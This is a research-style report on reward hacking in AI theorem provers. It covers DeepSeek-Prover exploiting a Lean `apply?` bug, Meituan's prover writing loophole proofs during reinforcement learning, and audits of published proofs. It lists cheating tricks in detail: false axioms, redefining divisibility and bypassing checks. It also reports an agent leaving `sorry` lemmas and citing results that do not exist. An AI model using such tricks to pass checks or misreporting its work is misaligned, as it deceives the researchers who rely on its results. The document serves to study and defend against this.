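DeepSeek sent the 671B model's 49 PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, and on June 3, 2025 he reported that all of them had passed SafeVerify. But when he compared the proofs with informal solutions, he found that two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much easier to prove. After DeepSeek tried the corrected versions, the count was 47 out of 657, or about 7 percent, the figure used in later work such as *Goedel-Prover-V2*. The proofs of the two flawed statements were valid and did not rely on the `apply?` bug.

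The bug affected the claim of 13 extra problems and a combined total of 62. DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025 and acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The forum discussion gives no exact count, so once the two appendix proofs are removed, the true number of extra problems could be anywhere from 0 to 11. The revised paper also includes an example of the prover exploiting contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem about an infinite periodic word. DeepSeek removed the false miniF2F proof from its download and changed the matching row of its validation results from 18 solved out of 18 to 17.

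### A bug in Lean or in the training pipeline?

Rute first called this a soundness bug in Lean. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug means the kernel accepts a false theorem, which had not happened. He mainly blamed an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called it a bad user interface bug. The "theorem" never entered the environment, so nobody could use it to prove anything else. Morrison thought any AI pipeline or homework grader should confirm that the theorem it is checking exists, because anyone can write a few lines that redefine the word `theorem` to do nothing, and Lean will then accept a file that "proves" a falsehood.

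Rute withdrew the term but stood by his complaint. He wrote that a student could have used the same trick to cheat on a Lean assignment, and he guessed that 99 percent of Lean users never run an external checker. Luigi Massacci doubted that figure, because people who write Lean by hand keep running into problems like this one.

Zhu at first blamed the read-eval-print loop, the program between DeepSeek and Lean, for not passing on the warning. He then found that the warning was still missing in a fresh project without that program, and concluded that the cause was in Lean. He accepted Morrison's point that, as far as kernel checking was concerned, this was no different from redefining `theorem`. But a file that redefines Lean's own commands looks suspicious, while these proofs used standard tactics and passed an ordinary build.

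Zhu also wanted `apply?` itself to stop closing goals that it could not prove. Massot objected that he did not want Lean to become less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, and Zhu answered that people would benefit too. Rute, who also disliked the hidden `sorry`, pointed out that Lean does not show a novice which tactic produced it.

Lean had a bug, and fixing it was the Lean developers' job. For a training loop, though, Massot and Morrison have the better argument. Prover developers can't know every way in which Lean may fail to report an error, but they can accept a proof only if the environment contains the right theorem with the right axioms. That rule would have stopped the false proofs in 2025 even if nobody had known about the bug. Rute replied that, in practice, people will be lazy and skip this check if Lean doesn't offer a tool that makes it easy.

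Lean now has such a tool, comparator, which matches the submitted theorem against a trusted copy of the statement. It seems able to catch problems like the `apply?` bug, because here there was no submitted theorem to match, which is how SafeVerify and the autograder caught the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write instead that comparator does not address such problems, because the bug operated below the level of tactics.

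### Did the prover learn the trick?

Nobody disputed that the prover had received credit for false proofs. It was harder to tell whether training had taught it to combine `apply?` with an open type level or whether it had done so by chance.

Zhu at first thought that the prover had probably got past DeepSeek's check with `apply?` alone, and that `Type*` in the miniF2F proof was a coincidence. The next day he found that the false proofs needed both, and he took back much of what he had said. The 7B model had brought in `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", he wrote, and he now suspected that it had really discovered and exploited the bug. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search, suggests that the 7B model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the 671B model did not. The tool blocks `apply?` by default.

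The argument that the model learned to use `Cardinal.toNat` in training is that the function has no mathematical purpose in these proofs. Converting a number to a cardinal and back gives the same number. The obvious explanation for these conversions is that proofs containing them had earned rewards.

But the published proofs are a selected sample. The prover wrote hundreds of thousands of attempts, many of them full of pointless steps, and the check passed a false proof only if it had both ingredients. Every accepted false proof would therefore contain both even if the prover had learned nothing. Showing that it had learned would require counting how often the detour appears in all of its output, including the rejected attempts, and comparing that with an earlier stage of training. Ren and colleagues wrote only that the 7B model used `Cardinal.toNat` "frequently".

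The PutnamBench score puts a rough limit on how far the prover had learned to use the loophole. The 7B model in direct mode made 1,024 attempts at each problem and solved 23 out of about 650. Even if all 23 were loophole proofs, which is certainly too many, only 3.5 percent of problems got one. If every problem was equally likely to get one, that is roughly one successful loophole proof in 30,000 attempts. The prover had therefore not adopted the loophole as a general method of proof.

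But Xin saw no `apply?` in V1.5's proofs, even though the gap already existed, and he described the behavior as new in V2. The 7B version of V2 started from V1.5's base model, so its use of `apply?` probably came from V2's training. This evidence is one person's recollection of the proofs he saw, though, and a trick that succeeds once in 30,000 attempts is easy to miss.

A later example makes the use of `apply?` look more like a recurring pattern. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* includes an attempt by the 7B model at `putnam_1997_b5`, a problem about towers of powers of 2. At the hard step, the proof tries two standard tactics, then `apply?` if both fail. The proof does not compile without `apply?`.

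The paper attributes this to the same Lean 4.9.0 bug, but its audit found `sorryAx` among the theorem's axioms. Lean can list a theorem's axioms only if the theorem is in the environment, and DeepSeek's false theorems were never added to it. This case was more likely an ordinary hidden `sorry`, which the experiment's filter missed because it searched for the word `sorry` and the proof never used it. This still suggests that the model uses `apply?` when other tactics fail, and anyone who builds on the published 7B model inherits that tendency.

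The truth is probably somewhere between these two accounts. Training seems to have made the 7B model more likely to end a failed proof with `apply?`, and perhaps to introduce cardinals, without making the combination common. This could have happened without the model representing the bug.

### Expert iteration or reinforcement learning?

The heading in the original paper attributes the new "skill" to reinforcement learning, as do most later descriptions of the case. Two details in the paper suggest that expert iteration may also have been involved.

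The false miniF2F proof is of a validation problem. DeepSeek used the validation problems in training and kept the test problems for evaluation. According to the original paper, 220 of the 222 validation problems were solved during that training. The finished 671B model later solved the other two, which were competition problems of a different type. The false proof is of an algebra problem, so that problem is one of the 220. If the file DeepSeek released is the one its training loop accepted, at least one proof that exploits a loophole probably entered the training data for the next round.

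GasStationManager thought the 671B model had written this proof, because DeepSeek corrected a table of that model's results when it removed the file. This would seem to conflict with the revised paper, which says the 671B model's output doesn't show this behavior. But the original paper credits the 220 solutions to DeepSeek-V3 working with a 7B prover, so a small model may have written the proof.

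The 7B model got its strange PutnamBench score in direct mode, which was trained mainly through expert iteration. In reasoning mode, the focus of the reinforcement learning, the same model solved only 11 problems.

However, the 671B model also went through expert iteration and reportedly did not develop the habit. The 7B model had its own round of reinforcement learning, and because both modes share one set of weights, a habit rewarded in one could appear in the other. The choice of problems for that round may also have contributed, if DeepSeek used the same faulty check to decide which ones the model could already solve.

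The evidence that could decide between the two is not public. DeepSeek has released the finished models and a set of accepted proofs, but not its training logs, the proofs it stored in each round or the rejected attempts. Counting how often `apply?` appears in the stored proofs from each round would show when its use began to spread. Xin left the project before his colleagues completed it and could not fill in the details.

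## Training runs in which cheating was measured

The files DeepSeek released show that its prover received credit for false proofs, but not how common such proofs became during training. In March 2026, developers at the Chinese company Meituan published figures on this for their own prover, an openly available model with 560 billion parameters. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the model began writing loophole proofs for most of its problems during reinforcement learning. The developers noticed, repaired the acceptance check and measured the difference.

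### A sudden jump in the pass rate

The model writes a Lean file, reads the compiler's messages and tries again. The developers trained it to translate problems into Lean, to outline proofs as a series of unproved lemmas, and to prove theorems.

The original check required the file to compile with no errors and no `sorry`, and its target theorem to match the one in the problem. The model could edit everything else, since a long proof may need its own helper lemmas, definitions and imports.

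Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The developers grew suspicious and found that the model was using the editable part of the file to cheat. They wrote a program that parses a Lean file into a syntax tree and compares it with the original problem, looking for additions that change what the theorem means or stop Lean from checking it. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

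The developers then had the model from step 100 of the original run and the model from step 96 of the repaired run write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The table shows how many proofs remained after each successive check.

| Check | Cheating run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
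| File also passes the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model had almost mastered its training problems according to the original check. The structural check flagged 713 of the cheating model's 999 apparently valid proofs (about 71 percent) and 203 of the repaired model's 702 (about 29 percent).

A check that the target theorem was unchanged removed only 4 of the cheating model's 1,003 files. The reward already included this check, so training gave the model no incentive to alter the theorem. Developers who looked only at the check's failure rate would have concluded that the model was behaving well.

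The cheating model also wrote fewer valid proofs than the repaired one, 286 against 499. If it had cheated only on problems it couldn't solve, the two numbers should be close. It probably cheated on roughly 200 problems that it could have proved, or could have learned to prove with the extra training. In the selection model, loophole proofs take over the hard statements first. By step 100 they seem to have displaced valid proofs on easier statements too. This would be expected once a trick works on almost any statement, because it then earns the reward more reliably than a valid proof.

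### Why the repaired model still had flagged proofs

The structural check flagged 29 percent of the repaired model's apparently valid proofs, even though such proofs no longer earned a reward. One likely reason is that the repaired run started from step 80, when the jump had already begun, so the model may already have been cheating. The table has no figures for step 80, so it can't show whether 16 steps under the new reward reduced the cheating or only stopped its growth.

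The training method may also have been slow to remove the cheating. Like DeepSeek's, it compares attempts at the same problem, so when every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from the cheats among them. It can learn to avoid cheating on such problems only by generalizing from problems where some other attempt succeeds.

Some of the flagged proofs may also have been legitimate. People who write Lean often add a notation or a local definition for convenience, and a strict comparison could reject a valid proof because of it. The developers do not report how often this happened or whether anyone read a sample of the flagged proofs.

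False alarms can't explain the main result. If all 203 flagged proofs from the repaired model were honest, the check would wrongly reject 29 percent of honest proofs. If it rejected the cheating model's honest proofs at the same rate, the 286 that passed would imply about 402 honest proofs in total, leaving about 597 loophole proofs, or 60 percent of the 999.

The check could also miss cheats. The developers based its rules partly on proofs from the cheating model, so the rules should catch that model's tricks better than new ones. The table supports the claim that the repaired model cheated much less and wrote many more proofs that passed the strictest check, but the abstract goes too far in presenting the new checks as a way to "eliminate" reward hacking.

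### Nine tricks of four kinds

The developers list nine ways of cheating and illustrate them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. In the problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that S contains every positive integer.

The simplest trick keeps the theorem's name but replaces its statement with something trivial. The original check already blocked this.

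A prover can cheat by adding an assumption that the proof can then use. It can declare a false axiom before the theorem or a contradictory hypothesis for the whole file.

Three tricks redefine a concept that the theorem uses. For example, the file can redefine divisibility so that every number divides every other. Every positive integer is then a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the proof takes a few lines. The theorem's text doesn't change, so a check that compares only the text will pass the file. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because it is valid under the new definition. The effect is the same as that of a misformalized statement, except that the prover introduces the error.

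The last three tricks skip part of the checking. A file can make Lean stop processing before it reaches the real theorem. It can use a marker that turns off some of Lean's safety checks, which lets a proof cite the theorem it is meant to prove. Or it can define new syntax that bypasses Lean's normal processing.

The developers wrote these examples as demonstrations, and some are hypothetical. In one hypothetical, the problem defines 2025 as a named constant, which the prover could reset to 15 so that the difference is always zero. The developers do not say how often each trick appeared, so the list shows what a check must cover but not which tricks caused the jump.

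Listing a theorem's axioms would expose the false axiom but not the redefined divisibility, because the proof that relies on the redefinition needs no unusual axiom. The comparator tool would catch the redefinition too. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, it compares the expressions Lean produces from the submitted file with those from a trusted file. The two versions of divisibility would give different expressions even if the theorems looked identical as text.

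Meituan's structural check examines the source text instead. This is faster and avoids running untrusted code, but the check has to anticipate every way the text can change meaning. That is hard in Lean because a file can redefine almost any part of the language.

A language model can also be used to read the proof. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without access to Lean, and both objected to the `apply?` line. Both also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof because they misread its chain of tactics. Thomas Zhu noticed that o3 had invented several errors in the false proof, and that Opus 4 had missed a real one, the exponent that Lean rounds down to zero. Current models are much stronger, but a training loop could rely on such a reader only if it rarely raised false alarms.

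### How much one run can show

These results come from one run of one model, and nobody has shown whether cheating would start in a second run, or at the same point. The developers tested only training problems, so the table doesn't show how the cheating affected scores on new ones. The two versions are also four training steps apart, but that difference is small next to the gap of 42 percentage points in flagged proofs.

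There is no comparison run with the structural check in place from the start. Such a run would show how much of the repaired model's remaining 29 percent came from the cheating before step 80.

The jump happened during reinforcement learning, one stage of a larger expert-iteration loop in which the improved model writes the training data for the next round. If nobody had noticed the jump, a model like the one at step 100 could have written that data, and about 71 percent of its accepted proofs would have been suspect.

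Two rules in the pipeline could have made this worse. The developers keep one solution per problem and favor solutions that are short or use fewer tool calls, which is likely to be true of many loophole proofs. They also drop a problem once the model has solved it on every attempt for two rounds in a row. A model that passes 98 percent of its attempts would meet this condition on much of the pool, so the developers would drop many problems that it had never solved without cheating.

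The team measured cheating in proofs but not in translations, where the check is weaker. A translation counts as correct if it compiles and two language models judge it faithful to the original problem. The model can call that same faithfulness check as a tool while it works and revise until the translation passes. With the tool, the model scored 100 percent on the test half of miniF2F and on ProverBench, as measured by the same kind of check. These scores show that the model can satisfy its judges, but some of its translations may still be wrong.

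The team also replaced some official benchmark statements with its own model's translations when it judged the official ones unfaithful, so the final model's proving scores, such as 97.1 percent on miniF2F, are not strictly comparable with those of other provers.

### Cheating that spreads through examples

A model can pick up a loophole from accepted proofs even if its weights don't change. *AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates programs from Dafny into Verus, a similar language for Rust programs. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B, stays fixed. After each round, the system adds accepted programs to a pool and includes a random few as examples in later prompts.

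Verus has a debugging statement that tells the verifier to assume something false, so any program can pass. A filter normally rejects programs that use it. The researchers switched the filter off and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first the model used the statement in only one program, but soon it did so in all of them. The number of accepted translations kept rising while the number of correct ones leveled off.

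When the researchers blocked that statement, the model found other shortcuts, such as trivial specifications and a rarer debugging feature that permits infinite loops. The experiment is small, but unlike the Meituan run, it compares results with and without a filter. It also isolates the effect of reusing accepted outputs, because the system had no reward to maximize.

The full filter in *AlphaVerus* has three parts. Simple text rules catch known escape statements, and a language model compares each translation with the original program. Another model tries to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If the trivial program passes, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation. The final collection contains 247 accepted translations and 579 example exploits that the system can use to find more.

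From the start of Tan's Dafny experiment, a program earned no reward if it changed the specification or used a known command for switching off verification. The model instead exploited specifications that were already too weak.

Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden command. A program that exploits a weak specification does neither, so it would not count toward the hack rate. Similarly, a prover could have a cheating rate of zero by this kind of measure and still get much of its reward from misformalized statements.

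### An axiom of False

*Graph2Tac* (2024) describes an earlier case that involved no reward for passing a check. Its models prove theorems in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. After testing them, the researchers discovered that three of the test packages contained inconsistent axioms. The package authors had included these for development or special purposes, not for free use in proofs.

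The tlc package had an axiom that states False, so a single use of it can finish any proof. A version of Graph2Tac that does not see the names of definitions used the axiom most, in 192 of 500 test theorems (38.4 percent). A simpler method, which picks tactics by similarity to earlier proofs, used an inconsistent axiom from another package for two theorems.

On tlc, the version without names appeared to do much better than the version with names, mostly because it exploited the axiom. The researchers therefore also reported results for only those theorems where no model had used the axiom.

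The model found this shortcut without training pressure, because the axiom was already in the package and the model was searching for anything that would close a goal. If a developer had trained on the accepted proofs, the training data would have included these 192.

### What other developers report

Published training setups differ in how much opportunity they give a prover to cheat. *Leanabell-Prover* gives a positive reward when Lean validates the whole proof. This guards against cheating only if the surrounding program also checks that the file contains the right theorem and no new axioms.

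AlphaProof has less freedom because it submits tactics one at a time inside a fixed theorem and never writes the surrounding file (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). When it finds a proof, a separate run of Lean checks a complete file containing the original statement, and a custom command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

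That last step is essential because AlphaProof's working environment contains two private axioms that could prove anything. One temporarily closes unfinished goals while the system tests a tactic. The other lets Lean conclude a statement from its refutation, which the system uses to turn a goal into its negation. When applied to False, this second axiom proves it immediately, as the axiom in tlc does. Because the axioms are private, the agent is less likely to use them, and the final check would catch a proof that did.

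AlphaProof's training also includes something close to GasStationManager's proposed test with known-false statements. The system randomly assigns the prover to prove or disprove each statement. Accepting both a proof and a disproof of the same statement would show that the system's check is faulty. But the system never retries a statement after accepting a disproof, so such a conflict could arise only if the proof came first.

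The translation side had a weaker safeguard. For problems that already had an expert translation, the developers kept a model's new translation for training if AlphaProof could prove it equal to the expert's. Lean treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, so this test accepts unrelated statements if AlphaProof can prove both, which is the weakness that SemantEq addresses. Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof little computing power for this step, which limits the problem to statements that are easy to prove. Experts later judged that the final system translated 60 percent of 50 Olympiad problems correctly on its first attempt.

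Harmonic's developers trained Aristotle on proofs that their search had found, after removing trivial ones. Where a problem came with an informal proof, a model also judged whether the formal proof was faithful to it, and the developers discarded unfaithful proofs. *Aristotle* presents these filters as part of the training method and does not state whether cheating prompted them.

### What silence in a report means

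The account of AlphaProof's main training phase mentions no cheating. This is reasonably good evidence that there was little, because the developers describe a check that covers the statement, the proof and the axioms. The absence of any mention is much weaker evidence when the check relies only on Lean's messages. DeepSeek's original paper, for instance, presented the false proofs as a new skill.

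Meituan's developers noticed the cheating because the pass rate jumped, but a team that watches its pass rate can still miss a smaller problem. With 1,024 attempts and a true pass rate of 70 percent, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.4 points. Loophole proofs that added two points would be hard to see, yet they would make up almost 3 percent of the accepted proofs. In the Countdown-Code experiments, an even smaller share could start widespread cheating.

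A strict check protects the training data, but it counts an attempted cheat as an ordinary failure. If Meituan had used the structural check from the start, its developers would have seen a normal-looking pass rate and might never have learned that some failures were attempted cheats. A report could then truthfully mention no cheating even if the model tried it often. To measure attempts, developers have to run the loose and strict checks on the same proofs, as Meituan did, and publish the difference.

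GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's released miniF2F solutions, and all passed except 11 that used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. This is reassuring about those proofs, but developers release only a finished model's successes, so outsiders can't use such a test to learn what earlier versions of the model were rewarded for.

Companies may also find exploits in training without saying how they found them. One of the two people betting on Lean's soundness in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers. The bettor says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of them by searching for them or noticed some when a model exploited them for reward.

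## Re-checks of published proofs

A prover's published score usually comes from the same kind of acceptance check that supplied its training reward. If the check has a gap, the prover can gain both reward and score through it, and the score alone won't show this. Outsiders can re-check the published proofs, but they need a check without the same gap. Auguste Poiroux's first re-check of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, for example, had the same gap as DeepSeek's own check.

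Developers usually publish one accepted proof per solved problem, so even a good re-check can't show how many attempts failed, or whether another accepted attempt used a loophole. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examined failures of their agent AlphaProof Nexus, which uses Gemini and AlphaProof to attack open problems. They read its most promising unfinished proofs for a random sample of problems. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`, even when prompted not to. It also left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results, but some of these results did not exist. A finished proof can't contain `sorry`, so a re-check of released proofs would not reveal this behavior.

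### Four checks on 635 proofs

*ProofGate*, an audit in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses four checks. The first lists the axioms each theorem depends on, the second scans the source for banned tactics, the third searches for a counterexample to the statement, and the fourth scores how closely the formal statement matches the English. The audit combines the results into a single figure, Faithful-Pass.

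If a statement has an accepted proof, finding a counterexample would show that the proof exploits a loophole in the proof checker. Like other searches for a disproof, a search for counterexamples can't catch vacuous statements.

The auditors checked 438 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B, each against the version of Mathlib it was written for. All 635 passed when Lean's compiler was trusted along with the kernel and the usual axioms. When only the kernel and the usual axioms were trusted, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 use `native_decide`. This result agrees with GasStationManager's earlier one.

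The perfect result for DeepSeek is less impressive than it looks, because the company had already withdrawn the false proof that forum readers found.

The alignment score flagged 15.2 percent of the statements in DeepSeek's test-half results as not matching the English. The auditors point out that this is within 1.2 percentage points of the error rate that Chen and colleagues' experts reported for miniF2F, but the two methods could have flagged different statements. The score comes from a model that represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists, and it probably misses small changes in notation, such as the missing type annotation in mathd_algebra_275.

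The third finding is that Goedel-Prover-V2's "released proofs" for miniF2F are the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, which the accompanying paper does not mention. Outsiders therefore can't check the reported score from the files. They can run the published model again, but the result may differ even if the original score was genuine. Gu and colleagues found that the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 90 percent of miniF2F with one version of Mathlib and 80 percent with a later one.

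### Loophole proofs in a tree search

In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported a much larger correction. Its researchers ran published provers themselves, so they could audit every proof that their check accepted, including the one for `putnam_1997_b5` that ends in `apply?`.

They were testing a form of tree search. For each problem, a model proposes next steps in English, and the prover writes complete Lean proofs that follow each step. A Lean server compiles the proofs. The search chooses which branch to explore next by adding the share that compile to a score from a critic model. With a budget of 32 attempts, the search runs four rounds, each with four steps and two proofs per step. The researchers compared this with 32 independent attempts, then repeated the comparison with 128 attempts.

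They then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof from three provers on four benchmarks, and stopped counting any proof that depended on `sorryAx`. If such a proof also contained a suspicious command, they deleted the command and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. Only the 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had such proofs, and only on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems in the version they used.

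| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| DeepSeek, independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 | 0% |

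With tree search and the larger budget, the audit cut the score of DeepSeek's model from 44 to 25, putting it behind Goedel's model, which stayed at 36. Quadrupling the number of independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the gain fell to one after the audit, in line with the selection model.

Tree search produced more loophole proofs than independent attempts did, but it also produced more genuine ones. At the larger budget, the ratio of loophole to genuine proofs was about the same for both methods. The researchers don't attribute the loophole proofs to the search. They ran PutnamBench only once per setting, so differences of a few problems could be chance.

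The independent runs imply a rate of roughly one successful loophole proof per 5,000 to 10,000 attempts, assuming all problems were equally likely to get one. This is several times the upper limit of one in 30,000 implied by DeepSeek's own PutnamBench score. One likely reason is that `apply?` could pass the check in the independent runs on its own, but passed DeepSeek's check only alongside an open type level. The experiment used Lean 4.15.0, which should issue a warning in such cases, so a filter that read the warnings would probably have caught these proofs.

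The same model got no loophole proof accepted on miniF2F or on two physics benchmarks. On one of the physics sets, the pattern appeared in attempts at only one of the 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the formal physics knowledge to write the code around the trick.

A second check changed much less in an experiment with newer models and a stricter first check. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose models 492 conjectures about integer sequences to prove or disprove. Because the models could run commands on their own machine and might have tampered with Lean there, Adamczewski took only the text of each proof, compiled it on a clean system and ran SafeVerify on another. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures.

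Adamczewski then ran comparator on all of that model's submissions. It confirmed all but the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of computing resources. The total became 144. The tree-search experiment used different models and a different first check, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in results.

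### Open problems proved in an unintended form

Several AI solutions to open problems had errors that no proof checker could have caught, because the proofs were valid. Many of these problems come from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. Google DeepMind and volunteers keep Lean versions of them in a public repository. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the repository, reports that it holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures.

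Erdős Problem 728 is about how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. In an early Lean version, the question was whether, for every ε > 0 and C > 0, there are whole numbers n > 0 and a, b > εn for which the divisibility holds and the gap exceeds C log n.

As written, this is trivial. Let n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1, where m is a positive whole number larger than ε. The gap is 2m, which exceeds C log n for every C because log 1 = 0. The division condition then requires m! · (m + 1)! to divide (2m)!, which always holds because the quotient is a Catalan number, and Catalan numbers are whole numbers. For m = 3, the quotient is 720/144 = 5. *Formal Conjectures* traces the error to the informal source, which omitted an upper limit on the gap and the condition that ε be small. The corrected version requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log n.

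On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős Problem #728 by Harmonic's Aristotle, based on an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), the problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague, and the proof settled one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum pointed this out, agreed on what the problem should say, and decided that the proof was only a partial result.

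Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and on January 6 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of that version. The final theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which rules out n = 1 and other easy cases. Lean accepted both proofs, and people noticed the difference only by reading the first statement and asking whether it was what Erdős had meant.

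Tsoukalas and colleagues found similar ambiguities when they ran their agent on 353 open Erdős problems. In two problems, the agent interpreted "density" as natural density, the limit of the share of the first N whole numbers that belong to a set, which doesn't always exist. After the agent found proofs using that meaning, the wording was changed to lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, both of which always exist. The agent solved the amended versions too. The team counts both among its nine solved problems, and experts compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture after each solution.

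In another case, the agent answered a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, but for real-valued functions. Green told the team that the question was about complex-valued functions. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved in Lean that the counterexample was correct.

A flawed statement does not always invalidate the result. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the same proof establishes the theorem without it.

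These errors arose when the provers were used on statements they had been given, so they are not evidence that training taught the provers to look for weak statements. Even without such training, a prover is more likely to solve a statement that a mistake has made easy. The repository's maintainers use this to find errors by regularly running AlphaProof on their statements. When they inspect the proofs and disproofs it finds, they mostly discover misformalized statements.

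### Standards for claims about open problems

A solution to an open problem attracts readers who may not know Lean, and a file that compiles can look more conclusive than it is. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute argued that the Lean community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs by cranks or AI systems. Rute wanted better guidance for people who claim a result, more testing of the comparator tool, and agreed-upon "challenge files" that state each theorem and leave the proof as `sorry`.

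In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev, who has used Aristotle on several Erdős problems, called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Alexeev had also posted proofs without realizing they used `native_decide`, and wanted the community's guide, "Did you prove it?", to warn about misformalized statements by name. Timothy Chow thought a famous conjecture was easier to check than an ordinary preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean lemma matches the one in the paper. Kevin Buzzard doubted that cranks would read any guidance.

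A reviewed challenge file prevents people from shaping the statement to fit a proof they already have. The Lean version of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used the statement already in the DeepMind repository, with changes only to things like imports and notation. Formal proofs of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of a result on the six-dimensional sphere also used existing statements from the repository.

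The statement can still be wrong. Joseph Myers noted in the discussion that the repository had more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting code outside Mathlib, including definitions, and anyone who trusts a statement also has to trust the definitions it uses. The maintainers require human review of every contribution and inspect any claimed solution by hand. By the time of the paper they had fixed 291 misformalized statements, of which 252 were translation errors, 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 were errors in the source.

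### How common each failure is

Published figures for the two failures cover different sets of proofs, and some sets have figures for only one.

| Accepted proofs | Number | Loophole proofs | Proofs of a faulty statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, miniF2F, as first released | 439 | 1 | 15.2% of the test half, by similarity score |
| Kimina-Prover-72B, miniF2F | 197 | 0 | no figure |
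| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B), PutnamBench | 49 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B), PutnamBench, tree search with 128 attempts | 44 | 19 | no figure |

The first three rows suggest that misformalized statements are much more common than loophole proofs in the files that developers release or submit for checking. Some of the gap arises because a statement can count as unfaithful and still be as hard as the original. The repository's maintainers audited 100 of their statements that were not tagged as open and found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker ones could give a prover undeserved credit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed with corrected benchmarks that statement errors can lower scores as well as raise them.

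Errors that make a problem easier affect about 3 percent of the repository's sample and 4 percent (2 of 49) of DeepSeek's PutnamBench results. Both rates are well above the 0.2 percent rate of loophole proofs in DeepSeek's first miniF2F release. The samples are small, though, and the maintainers call their 14 percent figure a lower bound.

The figures for solved open problems are harder to use. Tsoukalas and colleagues report 44 proofs of conjectures about integer sequences that a manual review found to be correctly formalized. Adamczewski takes this to mean that the reviewers found no misformalized statements among the 44. It could also mean that 44 remained after the reviewers discarded others, in which case the error rate is unknown. Outsiders can't repeat the whole review, because the team's public repository contains only 38 of the proofs.

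The fourth row reverses the order. When the first check was weak and the problems were hard, nearly half of the 7B model's accepted proofs were loophole proofs. The same conditions apply in a training loop with a weak check, where every accepted file can become training data before any outsider sees it. The low rate of loophole proofs among released proofs is therefore a poor guide to the rate during training.

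## Deliberate searches for errors in proof checkers

A soundness error is a fault in Lean's kernel that lets it accept a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every other theorem can then be proved too. The file can otherwise look correct, with no `sorry`, no extra axiom and the right theorem in the environment. Neither the false proofs that DeepSeek rewarded nor the nine tricks that Meituan listed needed such an error.

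Soundness errors used to be rare in Lean. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a project to verify a Lean checker in Lean, nobody reported one in the kernel in any release of Lean 3. The proof assistant Rocq had them periodically because its kernel contains many interacting features. But Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, so Lean 3's record is weak evidence that the Lean 4 kernel is sound.

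### Claude's search in March 2026

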